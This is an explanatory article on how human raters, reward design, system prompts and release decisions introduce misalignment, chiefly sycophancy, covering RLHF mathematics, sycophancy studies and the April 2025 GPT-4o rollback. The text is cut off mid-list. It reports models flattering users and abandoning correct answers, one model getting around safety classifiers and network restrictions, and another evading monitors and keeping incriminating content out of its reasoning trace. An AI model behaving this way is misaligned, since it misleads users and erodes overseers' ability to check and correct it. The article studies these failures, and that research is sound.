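# When human overseers introduce the misalignment they are meant to catch

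## Who oversees a model and where their errors can enter

Overseer-introduced misalignment is harmful or unwanted behavior in an AI model that its overseers caused or made worse by judging, writing or configuring something incorrectly. An overseer is anyone whose judgment, rules or instructions are used to train, direct or check a model. Overseers include paid raters who compare answers, users who click a thumbs-up, engineers who write scoring programs, and evaluators who decide whether a model is fit for release. For example, OpenAI began to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, three days after release because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the likely causes.

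### The steps and the people

Developers, the organizations that train models, build a chat model in stages, and different people act at each one.

| Step | Who oversees it | What a mistake there would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Engineers who choose and filter the text | Leave slanted or harmful material in, or strip useful material out |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Raters and others who write the examples | Teach the model to copy the examples' faults |
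| Preference comparisons | Raters; users who choose between answers | Record the worse answer as the better one |
| Reward model | Engineers who select the comparisons and train the scorer | Spread a recorded mistake to answers nobody judged |
| Reinforcement learning | Engineers who choose and weigh the rewards | Push the model toward whatever earns an undeserved score |
| Model specification | Rule writers | Ask for the wrong behavior, which faithful training then delivers |
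| System prompt | Operators, the companies or teams that deploy the model | Change every conversation at once, with no retraining |
| Evaluation before release | Evaluators | Let a fault through, or provoke harm with a badly built test |
| Monitoring after release | Staff who design the monitors and read the alerts | Leave bad behavior running |

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text. People choose the training text at this stage but don't grade individual answers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text used to train that model at more than ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The sources include web pages, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, work by professionals whom OpenAI or its vendors engaged, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4. A fault that overseers trained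 into an older model could therefore pass to its successors, though the summary doesn't show how often that happens.

A pretrained network continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually open account of how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so most mistakes could not be caught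 by comparing one contractor's judgment with another's.

The contractors' labels reflected both their own taste and guidance from OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say the resulting model follows the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. Anthropic still uses human raters, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among its crowd workers' tasks.

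### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on these comparisons. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. From economics comes revealed preference theory, which holds that one can learn what people want from what they choose. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the chat model against the reward model.

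A reward model is a second network that gives any answer a score. The usual way to train it uses a statistical formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here y and y′ are two answers to the same prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person has seen.

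The formula assumes that every answer can be placed on a single scale. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists the factors this one number combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's culture, the screen layout and the framing of the question. The formula doesn't separate the rater's mistakes from what the rater wants. If raters pick longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, length raises the score just as accuracy does.

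The third step trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers while charging it for drifting away from where it began:

maximize: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the model's answers y to prompts x. In the second, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities they assign to answers differ. The coefficient β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. InstructGPT's final version had a further term that continued to train the model to predict ordinary text.

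For a fixed reward model, the best possible solution gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reward model scores one answer δ points too high, the odds of that answer against any correctly scored rival therefore rise by a factor of e^(δ/β). When β is low, training pushes hard toward high-scoring answers (strong optimization pressure), and even a small δ matters a good deal. The penalty restrains deserved and undeserved changes in an answer's probability equally.

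Developers need the penalty because the score is only a stand-in for what they want. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model to represent true human preference. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized a system to score well on the smaller models. The system's scores from the smaller models kept rising, but its score from the large model peaked and then fell. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimization from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples. In over-optimization, the system does get better at what the smaller model measures, but that measure is wrong. The large model's labels were correct by definition in this experiment, so the whole decline came from the smaller models copying it imperfectly. When the people supplying the labels are mistaken, even a reward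 model that copied their judgment perfectly would reward the wrong behavior.

Commercial training now combines many rewards. In 2025, OpenAI described using signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules and whether users like the answer, and said that their relative weights shape the model's final behavior. The people who choose those weights are also overseeing the model, and raters don't see their choices.

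### Written rules, standing instructions and checks

A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. It guides several of the steps above, since raters and graders use it to decide what to reward and evaluators use it to decide what to look for. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to the company's specification, and a broad group of departments approves the final changes. The Model Spec contains hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override and defaults that others can change. It also ranks the sources of instructions, with OpenAI first, then operators (OpenAI calls them developers), then users.

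Operators give most of their instructions through the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation. The reward model and the penalty are not used at this point. Adding a sentence to the system prompt can change a product's behavior within hours, and deleting it usually reverses the change, whereas behavior learned in training can't be undone this way.

Before release, evaluators test the candidate model. In 2025 OpenAI listed automated test sets, hands-on sessions with expert staff, safety evaluations and small trials on real users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff could use it. Mistakes at this stage differ from the earlier ones because a test that misses a fault did not create it. The distinction is less clear when developers use test results to choose which version to keep. Ouyang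 and colleagues chose among versions of their fine-tuned model by the reward model's score, so the raters' preferences shaped the starting point of reinforcement learning as well as its target. Their main measure of success was again how often raters preferred the finished model's answers. They included raters who had produced no training data, which guards against the quirks of particular people but would not expose an error that both groups shared.

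Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI runs automated monitors over all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. For internal use, it also monitors the model's reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working through a problem before it answers. The company reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in that trace, and that in some tests Astra evaded the monitors when instructed to. An overseer who treats a trace with nothing incriminating in it as proof of good behavior would be making a similar mistake to a rater who trusts a confident tone.

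### Noise and bias

A rater's mistake matters much more when other raters share it. Errors in a shared direction, called bias, do not average out over many judgments the way noise does.

InstructGPT, for example, was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed, but the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors and possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, a readiness to admit uncertainty.

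A hypothetical example shows why the instruction would matter more than carelessness. Suppose 90 of 100 attentive raters would choose the plain answer over the hedged one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the plain answer a lead of about 2.2 points. If every rater misclicks at random one time in ten, the plain answer still wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and its lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. Training would move the model less, but still in the right direction. Suppose instead that nobody misclicks, but the instruction leads 60 of the 100 raters to choose the hedged answer. The hedged answer now leads by 0.4 points, and hiring ten times as many raters under the same instruction would only measure that wrong number more precisely. If these were the only two possible answers and β were 0.2, a model that began by hedging one time in five would end up hedging about two times in three.

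More general results agree with this. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, cites earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues finding that wrong labels leave the best solution unchanged, even at substantial rates, if they occur independently of the input. Errors that cluster where the model already fails, however, reinforce those failures. A misconception common among raters and on web pages would be an error of this second kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds a reason why models pick up systematic errors so readily. A simple habit such as sycophancy (endorsing or flattering a user against the facts or sound judgment) can account for a large share of the feedback, which makes training more likely to instill it.

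Agreement among raters is the usual check on their work, but it mostly detects noise. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. So the scores captured something the raters had in common, and they would capture a shared instruction to favor hedging in the same way. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists that labeling error can distort conclusions even when agreement is high. Casper and colleagues expect feedback on hard tasks to be biased in unknown ways, so the bias can't simply be subtracted.

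### Telling overseer error from other failures

Many bad answers have nothing to do with overseers. InstructGPT did worse on instructions with several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Better judgment by the raters would probably not have fixed this, because the model lacked the ability.

Other failures occur even when the model is capable enough and the instruction is sound. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company and found that it occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. Each time, it was trying to finish the user's task. The user made no mistake in asking for the task to be finished, but the request did not authorize these workarounds.

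Real cases mix overseers' errors with the model's own. If engineers had earlier rewarded finished tasks without checking how the model finished them, they would share the blame for such shortcuts. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few prompts of this sort, which would be a gap in what the overseers collected as much as a weakness in the model. OpenAI's list of reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec is also mixed. Training may inadvertently teach the wrong behavior, which is clearly an overseer's error. Training may also lag behind a change in the rules, can never cover every situation, and may produce right answers for reasons that lead to wrong ones in new settings, but none of these is clearly an overseer's error.

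The definition is counterfactual, so the direct way to test it is to correct the judgment, rule or setting and train or run the model again. This is easy for a system prompt but very hard for a large model's ratings, so evidence about training errors comes largely from smaller experiments and developers' accounts of their own incidents. The word "correctly" also requires a source of right answers that does not depend on the overseers being examined. Arithmetic has such a source, but there may not be one for judging which of two poems about a goldfish is better, an example Lambert uses. If there isn't, a rater who picks either poem has not made an error.

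## How raters' liking for agreement makes a model sycophantic

When a user states something false, researchers can check replies against an outside standard and count how often raters choose the wrong one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did this with the assistants of the time: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The paper first showed that these assistants were sycophantic. They gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it, and they often backed down from a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify the true author went along with the error.

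### What raters chose

To find out whether raters had rewarded this behavior, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 preference comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labeled the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from the labels. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the two preferences conflict when the user's beliefs are false.

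A second test forced that conflict, using 266 common misconceptions. Each sycophantic answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so the results apply more to very persuasive falsehoods than to ordinary ones. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually scored below a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% may therefore be due to the bare correction's lack of an explanation. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each pair of answers. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

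More recent data suggest a weaker and less consistent preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three human preference datasets by how much they validated the user. The more validating answer won more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where users of an open website vote between two models' answers) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

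The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and agreeing in those cases is not an error. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that even rewarding agreement when it is deserved might teach a model to agree more generally, but they did not train a model on the data to test this.

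### Models that agreed before anyone rated them

A preference for agreement in the ratings does not prove that the ratings made models sycophantic. In the tests from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), a user gives a short biography, reveals a view on politics, philosophy or AI research, and asks the model which side it takes. Larger models agreed with the user more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large models did so straight out of pretraining, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. However, a 2023 rerun of the AI-research questions on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no sycophancy.

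A model may already agree with some false beliefs when RLHF begins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how RLHF changes how often the model agrees with them.

### How optimization amplifies the preference

Their β measures optimization pressure directly. It is the reciprocal of the β in the previous section, so a larger β here means a stronger push toward high scores. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the answer's score. In this notation, the weight that ideal training gives each answer is e^(βr). The average of A after training is therefore E[A·e^(βr)] / E[e^(βr)], and subtracting its average before training gives

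change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

with everything on the right computed over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than corrections. Write p for the starting rate of agreement, m₁ for the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ for that of the corrections. Then

new rate of agreement = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

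and agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If p is zero, there is nothing to amplify.

When optimization pressure is weak, the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the direction of change depends only on average scores. The reward tilt is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. When it is positive, a little optimization makes the model more sycophantic.

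The tilt comes from mixed pairs, comparisons that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, B equals the mean reward gap. This is because the formula makes the difference between two scores equal to the log-odds of the raters' choice. Averaged over all mixed pairs, the score difference is the mean reward gap and the log-odds is B.

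An audit for political slant can easily miss this kind of bias. Raters could favor the left-leaning answer when the user leans left and the right-leaning answer when the user leans right. The dataset would look balanced, and B would be positive on both sets of prompts.

### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is not always positive when raters usually prefer agreement. B averages log-odds rather than wins, so a few strong preferences against agreement can outweigh many weak preferences for it.

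Suppose 90% of agreeing answers sound reasonable and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs overall. The log-odds are 0.405 for the first group and −4.595 for the second, so B, their weighted average, is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. Weak optimization would therefore slightly reduce agreement, mostly by removing the absurd answers.

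Stronger pressure reverses this. At β = 1, a reasonable-sounding agreeing answer has a weight of 1.5 and an absurd one has almost none, so m₁ is about 1.35, against 1 for the corrections. A model that began by agreeing 30% of the time would now do so 37% of the time. Although the majority was a poor guide to the average score, it predicted fairly well what happened once the absurd answers had dropped out. The reversal can also go the other way, because a few corrections with very high scores can dominate as β grows.

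Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. In one of the paper's constructed examples, B is positive but the reward gap is negative, because the raters' choices are inconsistent with any single scale. A second theorem shows that a B of 0.405 still guarantees a positive tilt if all the mixed-pair probabilities, true and fitted, lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's average error on those pairs is below about 3.6 percentage points.

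### From 60% of raters to 76% of answers

A simpler case shows how large the effect can get. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correction, they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, whichever two they see. All agreeing answers therefore share one score and all corrections share another, with a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, between them. The starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, which is odds of 0.43 to 1.

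Training multiplies those odds by e^(0.405β), which is 1.5 to the power β. At β = 1, the odds become 0.64 and the model agrees 39% of the time. At β = 5, training multiplies the original odds by 7.6 and the model agrees 76% of the time. An engineer who raised β from 1 to 5 to make the model more helpful would nearly double its sycophancy on this prompt, even though the raters' preference stayed the same.

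A low starting rate gives some protection. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach 1.5% at β = 1 and about 7% at β = 5.

Developers can also select for high scores without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance formula for this method, called best-of-N selection, with an answer's rank in place of its score. In the example, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N samples agrees. With four samples, the probability of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, again 76%. The result would be the same if only 51% of raters preferred agreement, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

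### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the tilt is positive in practice. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and had the user suggest an answer or challenge the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers with a system prompt that told a model to support the user, and 64 correcting answers with one that told it to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, meaning the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar across three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

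They then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N selection with a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with positive tilt and fell on those with negative tilt. This is good evidence that the measured tilt predicts the direction of change, because the split used only the scores of the original 128 answers and the test used new answers. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

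On most prompts, then, these reward models favored correction, and optimizing for their scores would reduce sycophancy. This fits what Sharma and colleagues found in 2023. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, but two forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

The 30–40% figure should be read with some caution. The two system prompts may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the experiment did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. Some of the tilt could therefore reflect a liking for an encouraging style. Also, not every prompt contains a real mistake. In one printed example, the user asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue. Finally, the experiment did not cover the much larger, private reward models that deployed systems often use.

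### A penalty that cancels the rise

The same mathematics suggests a repair: subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The weight of each agreeing answer shrinks by a factor of e^(−βλ), and agreement stays at its starting rate if e^(−βλ)·m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

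In the 60% example, every agreeing answer has the same score, so m₁/m₀ is e^(0.405β). The β cancels, so the penalty is 0.405 for any β. In the earlier case with the absurd answers, the right penalty would be 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5.

The result depends on the agreement detector, the program that decides which answers endorse a false belief. People often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one by framing the facts selectively. Suppose the detector misses a third of the agreeing answers in the 60% example because they agree only by implication. Those answers keep their full advantage, and training moves the model toward them.

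| Pressure β | Agreement without penalty | With a perfect detector | With a detector that misses a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 76% | 30% | 58% |

Penalizing agreement also does harm when the detector mistakes a true belief for a false one. Suppose a model agrees with a true belief 90% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. After such a mistake, the same penalty at β = 5 would cut agreement to 54%. To avoid this, the detector has to distinguish the user's false beliefs from the true ones, which is often what the raters failed to do in the first place.

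Even a perfect penalty only returns the model to its starting 30%. Shapira and colleagues did not try the penalty in training, but they point to earlier experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. It is still unknown whether the theoretically minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, which real training lacks.

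### When the rater wrote the prompt

Raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief because it seems kind to the user, whether or not they share the belief. They might also hold the same misconception and choose the answer they think is correct. If the second explanation matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labeling, produces more sycophantic reward models and chat models than independent rating does.

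The existing studies only loosely test whether raters favor agreement more when they wrote the prompt. The crowd workers in the misconception test had not written the prompts, and they still sometimes chose the sycophantic answer. Writing the prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a stranger may share a popular misconception. Among the three datasets, Chatbot Arena showed by far the largest preference for agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and its voters judge answers to their own questions. Yet hh-rlhf showed a larger preference overall, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe its raters as crowd workers choosing as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and participants. A proper test would have prompt writers and strangers rate the same answers.

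### How much of the sycophancy comes from ratings

Two recent studies followed open models through their training stages, and both suggest that most of the models' sycophancy does not come from preference comparisons. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by 4.2 percentage points on average. By the end of fine-tuning on example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training.

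These results are compatible with the theory, which predicts a rise only where the tilt is positive. Using a measure derived from the models' internal activity, Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three families, but the effect on behavior was small and inconsistent. Raters' preferences could also have entered earlier, because stronger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the example answers. The study could not trace that influence, and it covered only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

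Yao and colleagues measured two kinds of sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every pretrained model showed the first, deferring to a claim in the prompt, which is close to what Perez and colleagues had measured. The second, abandoning a stated answer when the user objects, came mostly from later training. When asked only "Are you sure?", the pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, while released models gave up more than half of the ones they held least firmly. But later training includes more than learning from ratings, and the effect of each stage varied between models. Tülu 3 gave in most after fine-tuning on example answers and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 gave in more after every stage.

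The two studies seem to disagree about how readily pretrained models drop correct answers, but the strength of the user's objections probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models did so very readily. Llama 3.1, the pretrained model behind Tülu 3, dropped correct answers 59% of the time, but their simulated user escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the same pretrained model switched about half the time once the user named a different answer.

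### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on about 3,300 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The models' rates of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models near the low end. The average rate across models was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised every model's rate, by an average of 7 percentage points. The wide range between models suggests that developers can keep sycophancy low, at least on this test.

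Sycophancy scores from different tests are not equivalent. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites findings that phrasing the user's view as a question rather than an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. Most benchmarks also use another model to grade the answers, often without checking its grades against human judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grading model and found that it matched human labels on about 92% of examples.

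Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, combined benchmarks with live conversations. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user on 71.7% of the AI-research questions from Perez and colleagues' test. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%. A system prompt to put accuracy before agreement raised its accuracy to 81.9%.

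About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of four versions of the assistant. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. Two versions told to be more agreeable did not get detectably better ratings than the default, which was already agreeable enough. A developer choosing between the default and the accuracy-first version by user satisfaction alone would have kept the default.

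## User approval as a reward: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. It had chosen the model largely by user satisfaction. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. On April 29, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account three days later.

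### What changed in training

OpenAI built its updates to GPT-4o by testing many small adjustments separately, combining them into one model and evaluating the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One of the changes was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI does not say what that signal was.

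Training combines several reward signals, so a change to one can reduce the influence of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the combined reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.12 points toward flattery. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.18. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training then makes flattery more common, as the previous section explained. Engineers who test the changes one at a time can therefore miss the fault.

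### The decision to launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. It then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily when they had it.

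OpenAI's automated tests of behavior also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In the remaining check, expert staff tried the model themselves, and some said it felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on what these testers said. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting. Either way, people who had spent time talking with the model noticed something that did not show up in the metrics.

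OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and it later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI made two errors. It trained the model on a combination of rewards that favored flattery, and then it released the model despite testers' doubts. The release didn't change the model, but it spread the effects of the training error beyond the trial users. The A/B tests were a poor check on that error because they measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

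### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* quotes one user who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT praised them for having said "something deep as hell." When another user asked whether it was right to save a toaster rather than three cows and two cats, ChatGPT replied that the choice was not "wrong" but "just revealing."

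By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify as a late March update called GG, was sycophantic too. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying." OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases are not evidence about the April update in particular, which was public for only a few days. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such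 crises.

### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI calls its account of the causes an "early assessment," and GG is a good reason to treat it as one, because a reward that OpenAI introduced in the April update cannot have caused flattery in a model from March.

OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' preferences before it added the thumbs reward, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred. Schechner and colleagues add that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The thumbs reward therefore increased an existing reliance on users' approval. This fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard about the internal inquiry, which concluded that OpenAI had given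 too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

A direct test would be to retrain the April update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models. OpenAI reports no such experiment. It says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What became of the promises and of GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes with their known limitations. In its first post, it had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

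OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. It sped up work on sycophancy tests, and it told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. Users can now choose from several personalities and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has since blocked a launch because of a model's personality.

The commercial pressure continued. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable." Many users found the new model cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals."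 According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it, since training on user signals had raised engagement considerably. That might be right, but higher daily use could not show that the worst effects were gone, because HH had raised daily use as well.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that feedback from the model's supporters had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that software developers could still use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they built their own versions.

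### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal Science, studied what happens when people ask chatbots about their own conduct. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, with answers from professional columnists or popular Reddit comments for comparison
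- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had said yes
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

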